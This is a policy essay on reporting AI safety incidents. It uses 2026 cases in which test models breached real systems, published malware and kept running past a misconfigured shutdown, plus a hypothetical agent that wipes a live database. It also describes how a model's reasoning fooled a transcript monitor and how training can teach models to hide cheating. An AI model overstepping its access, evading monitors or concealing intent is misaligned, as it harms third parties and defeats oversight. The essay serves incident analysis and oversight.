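An official who reads only that a developer's safeguards failed can't tell which remedy to ask for, or whether other companies need it too. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed that models under test had acted without permission on the open internet. All three could have reported that their safeguards failed, but each needed a different remedy. OpenAI's models had escaped a sealed sandbox through an unknown software flaw, so OpenAI had to harden the sandbox. Anthropic's had an open connection that nobody had noticed, so Anthropic had to check a setting. The UK institute, a government body that tests AI models, had given its model internet access on purpose, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It needed a way to stop a model that misused access it was supposed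 to have.

### How a safeguard can fail

| State | Meaning | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody had built or installed the safeguard | Build it |
| Deliberately off | Someone chose to disable it | Decide who may do that, and what must take its place |
| Misconfigured | A wrong setting stopped it from working | Correct the setting and check it before each run |
| Bypassed | It was on and correctly set, but the threat actor got round it | Repair the weakness and warn others with the same design |
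| Detected but not acted on | It raised an alert and nobody responded properly | Change who receives alerts and what they must do |
| Too slow | It worked, but only after the harm | Make it act before the model's action takes effect |

Developers often have a good reason to turn a safeguard off. For example, a test of whether a model can write malicious code is pointless if a classifier blocks every attempt. The report should therefore record who approved the change, why, and what protection replaced the safeguard. If officials treat every disabled safeguard as an offence, developers will test less.

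"Detected but not acted on" is probably the hardest state to admit, because it means the company had the information and somebody dismissed it. In an example from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated monitors flagged faulty training exercises, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag; a more sensitive monitor wouldn't have helped.

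### Eight layers, four questions

Developers usually protect a model with several layers of safeguards, and the layers may have failed in different ways. For each layer, the report should cover whether the safeguard existed, whether it was on, whether it worked, and how the developer knows.

| Layer | What it does | Good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model training and refusals | Makes the model decline harmful requests or stop by itself | The full transcript, and reruns from the same point |
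| Input and output classifiers | Screen requests and answers | Logged results, or a later test on the same transcript |
| Account controls | Check identities, limit use and ban users | The date of each check, warning and ban |
| Sandbox and network limits | Keep the model away from outside systems | A failed attempt to connect, made just before the run |
| Permissions | Limit the tools, files and keys the model can use | The access it had, compared with what its task needed |
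| Monitoring | Looks for dangerous behaviour automatically | The share of runs it covered, and the time of each alert |
| Human review | Lets staff judge flagged activity | Who read what, when, and what they decided |
| Shutdown | Ends the run | The time between the order and the stop |

The fourth question separates facts from assumptions. An engineer who reads "internet access: none" in a settings file knows only what somebody intended, until a failed attempt to connect shows that at least one route is closed.

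A safeguard can also be on without covering the activity that went wrong. Anthropic had been monitoring its internal coding agents, but it acknowledges that this monitoring missed evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments. OpenAI had likewise concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. A developer that reports that monitoring was on should therefore also state which activities it covered.

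### Anthropic's test runs

Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each one, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments.

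Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry removed it about an hour later. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

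On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into someone else's systems after its own target became unreachable. The table combines what Anthropic published about all four incidents.

| Layer | Existed? | On? | Worked? | How Anthropic knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Yes | Yes | No, although one model stopped late | Transcripts and reruns |
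| Classifiers | Yes | No, deliberately off | Not in use | It later tested them on three of the transcripts |
| Account controls | Not relevant, since no customer took part | – | – | – |
| Sandbox and network limits | Yes | Misconfigured | No | Transcripts show contact with real systems |
| Permissions | Partly | Runs were separate from Anthropic's internal systems, but prompts set no limits on targets | Partly | Its account of the set-up, and the prompts |
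| Monitoring | For some high-risk tests | Mostly on samples, after the run | No, too slow | The July review found what it had missed |
| Human review | Yes, but not thorough | Partly | No | Anthropic's own admission |
| Shutdown | Yes, in the January run | Misconfigured | No | The model tried to give up eight times |

No safeguard ended any of the four incidents, even though each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The Mythos 5 session timed out, the January run used up its allowance of text, and the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely lost access when the victim's server stopped responding. Even a monitor that checked every few hours would have had a chance to stop them.

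The research model stopped on its own, but when Anthropic reran it from that point, it backed away in only about one attempt in twenty. A report based on the transcript alone would have credited the model's training for an outcome that was mostly luck.

In July, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but gave no test results. The September tests supported this claim for the classifiers, which flagged the exercises within the first few thousand words. However, a monitor that Anthropic uses to review transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. A developer that claims its normal safeguards would have prevented an incident should therefore test each one and report the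 results separately.

In August, Anthropic admitted it had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside evaluators to check that configuration before every test. To address the missing limits on targets, it wants prompts to give instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false ("You do not have internet access"). To address the slow monitoring, it built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before the model carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. This classifier replaces the ones for public models in the many tests where those still have to be off.

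Anthropic made all of these findings about its own safeguards. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic's research is a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

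### The nuclear model

American nuclear plants have reported failures of this kind in a standard form for more than forty years. The rule in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensee Event Report System* took effect on 1 January 1984 and set the same requirements for all operating plants. A plant's operator now has 60 days after discovering a failure to file a Licensee Event Report.

According to a Brookhaven National Laboratory study for the regulator, the reports help analysts find precursors of accidents and spot trends, and supply data for calculating how reliable parts are and how likely accidents are.

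Section 50.73(b) of the federal energy regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, requires the operator to report each failed part's failure mode, mechanism and effect. If a pump doesn't start because its motor has burnt out, and one cooling loop gets no water, the mode is the pump's failure to start, the mechanism is the burnt-out motor, and the effect is the dry loop. The operator must separately report the cause, such as a missed scheduled replacement of the motor. A parallel rule in the same code, also on eCFR, requires the same fields.

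The table applies the main items to AI, using Anthropic's case as an example.

| Nuclear report | AI equivalent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systems out of service at the start that contributed | Safeguards that were absent, off or misconfigured when the run began | Classifiers off, internet connection open |
| Cause of each failure or human error | Why each safeguard failed | Misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular |
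| Mode, mechanism and effect | What the safeguard didn't do, how it failed and what followed | The January model's command to stop did nothing, because of a wrong setting, and the run continued |
| How the operator discovered the failure | The log, review or outside call that revealed it | A review after another company's incident |
| Maker and model number of the failed part | Supplier and version of the failed tool | Irregular's test environments |
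| Time until the system was back in service | Time until the safeguard worked again | Testing stopped on 23 July and had resumed by 31 August |
| Other systems that could have done the job | Other safeguards that were available | Classifiers that Anthropic already used on public models |
| Corrective action | Repairs, with dates | New blocking classifier and rules for evaluators |
| Earlier similar events | Earlier escapes, alerts or wrong settings | The January incident |

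The item on other available systems matters a great deal for AI. A sandbox failure is far more serious if the sandbox was the only protection than if a classifier and a live monitor were also working, even if the damage is identical.

The nuclear rule is weaker on earlier events because it covers only those "known to the licensee" at the same plant. In July, Anthropic could honestly have answered that it knew of no earlier case, although the January incident was in its records. An AI form should also include questions about how the developer searched for earlier cases and whether the supplier of a failed tool knows of similar cases among its other customers. Arnold and Llerena also want companies to disclose earlier incidents that should have alerted them to the risk.

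The nuclear report also has a sensible standard for clarity. Its narrative must make sense to someone who understands nuclear plants in general but doesn't know the one involved. For AI, the equivalent reader would be an engineer at another developer, who would understand "sandbox" but not the reporting company's internal name for it.

Some parts of the plant reporting system don't transfer well to AI. Plant operators must report most occasions when certain safety systems activate, even if they work. An AI company's classifiers may block requests all day, so the same rule would overwhelm an agency with reports. Unlike a burnt-out motor, which fails every time, an AI model can behave differently each time it receives the same instructions, so one successful test is weak evidence that a safeguard is reliable.

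### Near misses

Clause (b)(2)(F) in the U.S. House of Representatives text of Rep. Moran's bill would require developers to report a near miss when one of the other events in the bill was "reasonably likely to occur", posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was prevented only by circumstances unrelated to the developer's safeguards. The clause lists examples of such circumstances, including a third party's actions, a user's lack of ability or intent, and "other fortuity".

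If a model gave a user accurate help with a chemical weapon and the user failed because he couldn't handle the materials, the developer would have to report it, because its safeguards had already failed. The developer would also have to report a serious attack by its model on a water utility if only the utility's own firewall stopped it. If the developer's classifier had stopped the attack, this clause would not apply, though another clause covers a model's attempts to gain unauthorised access.

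The Mythos 5 package was an incident and possibly also a near miss. It harmed one security company, whose database the model entered. But Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security firms checking new software for threats, and the registry removed it before anyone else is known to have installed it. Neither fact was due to Anthropic's safeguards. A lawyer could still argue that wider harm was never "reasonably likely", or that it would not have threatened public safety.

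Anthropic's August search also found incorrect sandbox settings that its models had used without compromising any outside system. Whether such cases qualify depends on why they went no further. The developer's safeguards worked if a second barrier stopped the model, but not if the model just had no reason to continue. The safeguard section should therefore always state what stopped the event.

The nuclear rule instead says an operator must report any condition that "could have prevented" certain safety systems from doing their job, whether or not the plant needed them at the time. The operator doesn't have to report the failure of a single component if backup equipment in the same system was ready to do the work. Under this standard, a developer would report an open internet connection in a dangerous test even if it found the connection before any model used it, unless another barrier would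 have held. Moran's clause probably wouldn't cover that case, because no harm was yet likely.

The nuclear reporting test would produce more reports, but it seems better for safeguards because engineers can check whether a safeguard works and whether there was a backup. They would have to guess how likely the harm was, and a company has an incentive to guess low.

### Would the details do harm?

Details of a bypass that still works, or of a safeguard layer that doesn't exist yet, could help the next attacker, so they belong in the restricted annex until the developer has dealt with the problem. A connection that the developer left open by mistake and has since closed can go in the summary.

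Some developers publish weaknesses they haven't finished repairing. In September Anthropic disclosed that a model's reasoning could mislead the company's transcript monitor, promised a fix and ran an additional monitor in the meantime. The transcript monitor covers Anthropic's internal use of its models, so few outsiders could exploit the weakness, and other developers learned to test their own monitors for it. Arnold and Llerena accept that dangerous information can leak, but argue that public discussion of the Hugging Face breach let outside experts give invaluable help in analysing it.

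According to the NRC's *50.73 Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance*, the agency posts some reports online when they reveal a manufacturing defect that has caused, or could cause, the loss of a safety function. It does this to share experience across the industry and make reactors safer. This is a partial precedent for AI, because nuclear operators need a licence and so risk more by keeping quiet than an AI company that no agency inspects.

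The other objection is that detailed reporting puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because a developer with good logs will have more faults to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company is penalised for finding a problem. That might work for yearly statistics, but there are so few frontier developers that an official could often guess which one a detailed report came from.

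A compulsory table helps more, because every developer has to answer the same questions and an empty row stands out. Officials could treat "not known" in several rows as a reason to ask further questions, so that developers wouldn't benefit from keeping poor records. Developers that withhold an incident also risk having it exposed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* carries a Reuters account of how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters made it public.

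None of this helps if a company never looks for incidents. Anthropic found its January incident only while collecting transcripts for METR. It then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other case as serious. The form should ask every developer how many runs it searched, over what period and by what method, so officials can tell a careful search that found nothing from no search at all.

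## Causes and context

An official can learn from a developer's account of its safeguards why nothing stopped the incident, but not why it began or whether the same thing could happen at another company. To explain that, the developer has to put the events in order and then work out which of them helped cause the incident.

Suppose a company that delivers medicines to pharmacies uses an AI agent to maintain its software. One night goes badly:

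1. On 1 March the developer releases a new version of the model behind the agent.
2. On 3 March at 23.40 a manager tells the agent to repair a fault in the delivery schedule before drivers arrive at 06.00.
3. At 02.10 the agent tries to test its repair on a practice copy of the order database. The practice copy is offline.
4. At 02.14 it runs the test on the live database instead, which wipes the day's orders.
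5. At 02.20 the developer's monitor flags the command. Nobody reads the alert until 08.00.
6. Pharmacies receive no insulin that day, and two patients go to hospital.

### From a sequence to a cause

The list gives the chain of events, with the time of each and no judgement about which were important. Each line should come from a record, such as a log or an email, so that someone else can check it.

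The root cause was the agent's permission to change the live database. Without that permission, the agent could not have wiped anything. The practice copy's outage was a contributing factor. If the copy had been working, the orders would not have been lost that night, but the agent might have taken the same shortcut at the next obstacle.

The unread alert was another contributing factor. The orders were already gone by 02.20, but staff who read the alert then might have restored them before the drivers arrived. The developer should therefore specify which event it is explaining, since the unread alert did not cause the loss of the orders but contributed a lot to patients being hospitalised.

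The developer also has to decide how far back to trace the causes. A default setting let the agent change the live database, and someone chose that default, perhaps to make the product easier to install. Aviation investigators use a scheme that sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that preceded it, poor supervision, and the practices of the whole organisation. An investigator who stops at the first level will conclude that the model needs better training, and the unchanged default will cause the same problem for the next customer.

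### The "but for" test

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* treats an AI malfunction as a cause of a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. Lawyers call this the "but for" test, though the draft doesn't use that name. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarizes the test as whether the harm would have occurred "but for the AI system".

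Those two versions can give different answers. If the AI system had not been used, a tired programmer would have repaired the delivery schedule by hand and might have wiped the orders himself. If the agent had not malfunctioned, it would have told the manager that the practice copy was offline, and the orders would have survived. The Commission's version is more useful for preventing a repeat because it isolates what went wrong. A developer that applies the test should describe the alternative it used for comparison.

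A malfunction can also cause harm indirectly, through a later step. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on that reading and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. Similarly, the agent in the pharmacy case never dealt with a patient, but the wiped orders led to the missed deliveries.

The Commission would limit causation to cases where people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. That limit may be fair to a company that sells credit-scoring software, but it would suit a frontier developer's report less well, because officials especially need to hear about kinds of misuse that nobody foresaw.

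The draft covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, but not frontier models as such. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for the duty to report. The EU has since postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a list from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, that still describes the guidance as a draft.

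The test works badly when several systems cause a harm together. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes a single system and a single failure. They describe pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another until prices rose, without anyone arranging it. Prices might have risen even without any one of the algorithms, so an investigator who tested them one at a time could clear them all. The draft's examples of indirect causation each involve one AI system and the people who relied on it. A developer whose agents acted as a group should also apply the test to the group, for instance by asking whether the harm would have occurred if the agents had been unable to exchange messages.

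Under the root cause item in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a developer would divide the pharmacy case into outputs, inputs and failed safeguards. The output is the command that ran the test on the live database. The inputs are the manager's instruction, any standing instructions and the error message about the practice copy. The failed safeguard is the alert that nobody read.

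The agent's permission to change the database doesn't belong under this item, just as the contractor's access didn't in the hospital case. The permission let the command take effect but didn't lead the model to write it, so the developer should count the missing access limit as a failed safeguard.

### Which context matters

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

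- **System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, training methods, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer attaches to every use) and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion: the task, the tools and the information available.
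- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The term doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

System and contextual factors produce the cognitive error, which is the last step before the harm. "The agent chose the wrong database" therefore describes the error but not its cause. The cause might be a system factor, such as training that rewarded finished tasks, or a contextual factor, such as the six o'clock deadline. Separating system from contextual factors also helps officials see who can act. If a malicious web page hijacks an agent, the developer can improve its filters and the customer can block the page. Some causes belong in both groups, and Ezell and colleagues advise putting them wherever the remedy is easiest to see.

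The three groups of causes have no heading for company decisions, although they were partly based on aviation's scheme. A government form needs one, because a rushed release can cause an incident just as a badly written prompt can. The table below adds headings for company decisions and earlier warnings.

| Context | What the developer should supply | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The user's request and the system prompt in full, with recent changes | Whether someone told the model to do it, or failed to rule it out |
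| Incentives | What training rewarded, and how the task was scored | Whether the harmful act was a short cut to a good result |
| Tools and permissions | Each tool, and the access the model had compared with what it needed | Whether narrower access would have prevented the harm |
| Other agents | How many there were, who ran them and how they communicated | Whether the harm came from one agent or from several together |
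| Release pressure | Planned release dates, tests that staff shortened or skipped, and who approved this | Whether the company accepted a risk to save time |
| Earlier warnings | Alerts, complaints and worrying test results, with the response to each | Whether the company could have prevented the incident |

Small changes to the system prompt can have large effects. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced this to a change to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. An incident report that included only the users' questions would have left out the cause.

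Release pressure is the hardest cause to report honestly, because few companies record that they rushed a release. The report should therefore give the planned and actual dates of testing and launch, which are easier to check than motives. If the developer cut a two-week test to four days just before a launch, an official can judge whether release pressure contributed to the incident.

### Why a model's behaviour is hard to explain

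A language model's behaviour varies between runs because the model normally chooses its words partly at random, so a handful of reruns can mislead. Anthropic's research model backed away from its real target in only about one rerun in twenty. If the company had tried only ten reruns, there would have been about a 60% chance that none matched the original run.

Several changes can also combine to produce a fault that none would produce alone. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then became excessively flattering. The company could examine every part of the system, yet it wrote only that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial, "may have played a part" together. If OpenAI had tested the changes one at a time, it might have found no fault in any of them.

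A model's explanation of why it did something is weak evidence, because the model composes it when asked, to fit the conversation so far, and may have no access to what produced the earlier act. Models can also be wrong about what they did, as Claude was about the passwords in the GTG-1002 case.

Many models write out their reasoning, often called the chain of thought, before they act, and that timing makes it better evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in which a model's written reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat on a coding task by skipping the tests. But they also cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces the model's answer.

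Baker and colleagues found that a model strongly penalised in training for reasoning about cheating could learn to hide its intentions and go on cheating. A developer that submits a model's written reasoning as evidence should therefore report whether training rewarded or punished the content of that reasoning. If it did, the absence of suspicious reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

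Investigators still need the model's reasoning, because it can help them distinguish between explanations that look identical from outside. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. From the public record, they couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. The first would call for separating emails from instructions more clearly, and the second for changing how the model responds to instructions it recognises as hostile.

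### Replaying the incident

If the records are good enough, the developer can recreate the original situation and rerun it. Suppose it recreates the pharmacy incident in a sealed environment, with the same model version, instructions and offline practice copy, and reruns it 100 times. The agent doesn't touch the stand-in for the live database in any of the runs.

Those 100 clean reruns are quite compatible with an agent that wipes the database one time in a hundred. If the agent wipes the orders with probability p in each run, the chance that all 100 runs come out clean is (1 − p)^100. This is about 37% for a rate of 1% and just under 5% for a rate of 3%.

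If the agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean reruns is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance equals 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this bound is close to 3/n when n is large. With 95% confidence, a hundred clean reruns therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 3%, and a thousand rule out rates above about 0.3%. If customers put the agent in this situation 10,000 times a month, even a rate of 0.3% would mean 30 wiped databases a month.

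The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The runs are independent and have the same failure rate.** If the developer fixes the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, 100 reruns may amount to one run repeated 100 times.
- **The replay matches the original.** A website may have changed since the incident, or its owner may have repaired the flaw, so the developer often has to replace it with an imitation. The model may also behave differently if something in the imitation suggests a test.
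- **Someone would notice a recurrence.** A checker that looks only for wiped orders would miss a run in which the agent corrupted them.
- **The developer reports every rerun and chose the number in advance.** A company that discards awkward runs, or restarts the count after each failure, can always reach 100 clean ones.

The bound applies only to the situation the developer replayed. A different obstacle at a different customer may produce a much higher rate.

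Replay is more informative when the developer changes one factor and compares the results. Suppose the new version of the model wipes the orders in 40 of 100 reruns and the old version does so in 2. If we assume that the new version fails whenever the old one would have, about 38 of those 40 failures would not have happened without the update. This easily meets the Commission's standard, which requires only that the harm would probably not have occurred otherwise.

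If the old version had failed 25 times, only 15 of the 40 failures would be due to the update. The update would still be a contributing factor, but the orders would probably have been lost even without it. For a model, the "but for" test therefore compares failure rates, and the developer should report both counts along with its conclusion.

### Records to keep

Investigators can't trace an incident's causes if the developer has overwritten the logs or deleted the model version. Ezell and colleagues list what a developer should put in an incident report and what it should keep in case investigators ask.

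| Records | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing private | All inputs and outputs of the model and the other components, including written reasoning, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| The system | Exact version, links to published documents, and settings such as the random seed, if they aren't sensitive | Training methods and data, test results, risk measures, and a log of changes to each version |
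| Tools | Name, version, what each tool let the agent do, and what access it required | Each attempted action and the response, how the agent got access, any errors, and the state of the tool before, during and after |

Developers can easily overlook the state of the tools an agent used. In the pharmacy case, a log of the agent's commands wouldn't show that the practice copy was offline for planned maintenance, which the developer would need to know to reconstruct the night's events accurately. Some of this information is on the customer's computers, so the developer has to ask for it quickly.

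Keeping all logs is expensive and bad for privacy, because they contain people's conversations. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage altogether. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare intrusion. If a customer's agent had done the same thing and nobody had flagged it, a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted before the discovery. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent has access to people's accounts.

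Repairs can also destroy evidence. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering it during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* lists software updates, configuration changes, altered log files and disabled monitoring tools among the changes to consider. A frontier developer can't leave a dangerous model running to preserve evidence, but it can stop the model, save a copy of the weights, settings and logs, and repair another copy.

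### Known and potential causes

Outside analysts have had to work without such records. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents the classification that the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports, uses for the technical causes of failures. The classification covers the AI system's goal, which analysts nearly always know, its methods, which they can often find out, and the technical cause of the failure, which usually requires expert judgement. The database records known and potential causes in separate fields so that readers can tell established facts from expert inferences.

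A label may be accurate but too broad to help anyone find a remedy. The database listed "distributional bias" as the cause of a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities. Ezell and colleagues note that an analyst with the developer's records might have established whether the bias came from the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training.

A developer's report should make the same separation between known and potential causes. Before any reruns, the entry for the pharmacy case might be:

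| Factor | Role | Status | Evidence, or how we will check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could change the live database | Root cause | Known | Account settings and the log of the command at 02.14 |
| Practice copy offline | Contributing factor | Known | Error message at 02.10 |
| Alert unread for over five hours | Contributing factor | Known | Alert log and staff rota |
| New model version works round obstacles more often | Root cause | Potential | Run the old and new versions 100 times each |
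| Deadline in the manager's instruction | Contributing factor | Potential | Repeat the reruns without the deadline |

A developer worried about lawsuits might put every embarrassing cause under "potential" and leave it there. The last column makes this harder because the developer must name a check for each suspected cause, and an official can ask for the result.

### Who should analyse the causes

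Usually only the developer can fill in such a table. But according to Ezell and colleagues, developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings and may not use the best methods of causal analysis. If the analysis stays inside the company, nobody else can check it.

The incidents of 2026 support both sides of this argument. Anthropic published reruns showing that its research model's restraint was mostly luck, which a company concerned only with its reputation would have withheld. But its first search missed the January incident. OpenAI had to correct what it told Australia about credentials, and the first explanation of the Hugging Face breach also changed.

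A developer's account is least reliable when it assigns blame to someone else. Anthropic may be right that a misunderstanding with its supplier, Irregular, left its tests connected to the internet, but a report that gives this as the cause should also include the supplier's account.

Governments can't easily take over the work. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack technical expertise, and that no secure system yet exists for sharing evidence as sensitive as a model's written reasoning. They suggest that after severe incidents, developers give investigators supervised access to the model, either on company premises or through a special interface. Developers already cooperate in similar ways on tests before release, as OpenAI did when the British and American AI safety institutes evaluated its o1 model in 2024.

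The developer could then write the first analysis, and investigators could rerun the incident themselves when the harm was serious enough to warrant it. METR's review of the Anthropic incidents is close to this arrangement, but no law required Anthropic to agree to it. The state reporting laws don't give officials similar access, so after a serious incident they would need the developer's consent.

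## How to report when facts are still missing

On the day it discovers an incident, a developer may have only an alert and an engineer's concern, and a full account of the causes may take two months. Officials can do most to limit the harm in the first few days, when a report will be shortest and most likely to contain mistakes.

Delaying a report doesn't guarantee its accuracy. OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion and still had to correct its account of the credentials.

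Regulators of medical devices, banks and listed companies have dealt with this conflict for much longer than AI regulators, and an AI incident form could borrow most of what it needs from them.

### Reporting on a reasonable belief

If the reporting period starts only when a developer knows its weights were stolen, the developer can spend weeks confirming the theft before it has to report. In the U.S. House text of Rep. Moran's bill, the seven-day reporting period starts when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred. The threshold for weights is lower still, because the bill lists "evidence that model weights have been exfiltrated" (copied out without permission) as itself a reportable event.

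The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers incident reports, sets a similar test. A signatory must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. The chapter's definition of weight exfiltration includes unauthorised access to the weights as well as their transfer, so a signatory apparently couldn't delay its report on the grounds that no transfer had been proved.

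A low reporting threshold only works if the first report can be incomplete. Moran's bill requires the developer to report only what it knows "at the time of submission", and subsection (e) directs the Secretary of Commerce to design the rules, as far as practicable, so that developers can report promptly while facts are still missing. But this instruction gives no assurance to a developer whose first report turns out to be wrong.

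A rule that requires developers to report only what they know still favours those that haven't investigated. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter rule for medical device manufacturers. According to its *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers*, a report must include everything "known, or reasonably known" to the company. This covers information the company already has, could get by contacting the hospital or importer, or could find by testing the device. Under the same wording, an AI developer couldn't leave out something in its own logs by saying it didn't know about it.

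### Reports in stages

The EU Code lets a developer spread its report over months. The first deadline depends on what happened and is counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
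| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A developer gets twice as long to report a death as to report a theft of model weights. This is probably because a breach can keep spreading while officials wait, although a model that has contributed to one death may also contribute to another.

The EU's NIS2 directive, which sets cybersecurity rules for companies in sectors such as energy, transport and health, has shorter reporting stages and requires much less in the first report.

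| Stage | EU Code of Practice | NIS2 directive |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 to 15 days: dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model, evidence of its involvement, response, and advice to the authorities | 24 hours: an early warning, including any suspicion of a malicious act |
| Middle | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved: corrections, and further items as the developer obtains them | 72 hours: a first assessment of severity and impact |
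| Final | 60 days after the incident is resolved: all nine items, including the root cause analysis | One month after the 72-hour report: a detailed account, including the likely cause |

The Code's seven opening items are hard to establish in two days, particularly the chain of events. A signatory therefore has to give them only to the best of its knowledge, which act legal describes as a duty "to report what is known". The signatory must record in the report which items it doesn't have yet.

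An AI incident form could combine the two schemes. The developer would send a NIS2-style warning within 24 hours, when officials mainly need to know that something is wrong and whom to call. It would send the Code's seven items within a week.

The Code's final reporting stage doesn't suit stolen weights well, because an incident can count as "resolved" while the thief still has a copy. The Code considers an incident resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The developer then owes one last report within 60 days, but the Code sets no timetable for reporting anything the developer learns about the copy afterwards. A form should let the developer or the recipient reopen the case.

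### Why a blank isn't enough

An empty box on a form can mean four different things, and an official would respond differently to each.

| Status | What it tells the official | Example from an AI incident | What the official can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The question doesn't fit this event | Jailbreak method, when nobody prompted the model | Move on |
| No information yet | The developer is still looking | Whether the intruder opened other files | Expect an answer by a stated date |
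| Unknown | The developer has looked and can't find out | Contents of a log that the system had already overwritten | Stop waiting and look elsewhere |
| Asked but unavailable | Somebody else has the answer and hasn't given it | Name of a hosting company's customer | Ask that company, with legal powers if necessary |

The first three come from an old FDA instruction sheet for device reports, which abbreviates them as NA, NI and UNK and explains NI as "no information yet but maybe later". The fourth matters most when a government has powers the developer lacks, which will often be true when the evidence is on another company's computers.

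FDA's guidance tells device manufacturers not to fill in only the parts of a report they have information for, because the agency couldn't then tell what was unknown from "what information was simply overlooked". A company that leaves the box for a patient's identity empty may get a letter requesting the missing data. A company that hasn't explained why a device failed must still enter a code for its conclusion, even if that code means "no conclusion can be drawn".

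FDA isn't consistent about this. Its 2025 instructions for the same form direct filers to leave a section blank if the information is "unknown, not available or does not apply", which merges three of the four meanings. The difference may arise because those instructions also cover drugs and cosmetics, for which many of the form's boxes are irrelevant. An AI form will have far fewer users and boxes, so there is little reason to accept blanks.

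### Supplying the missing facts, and correcting the wrong ones

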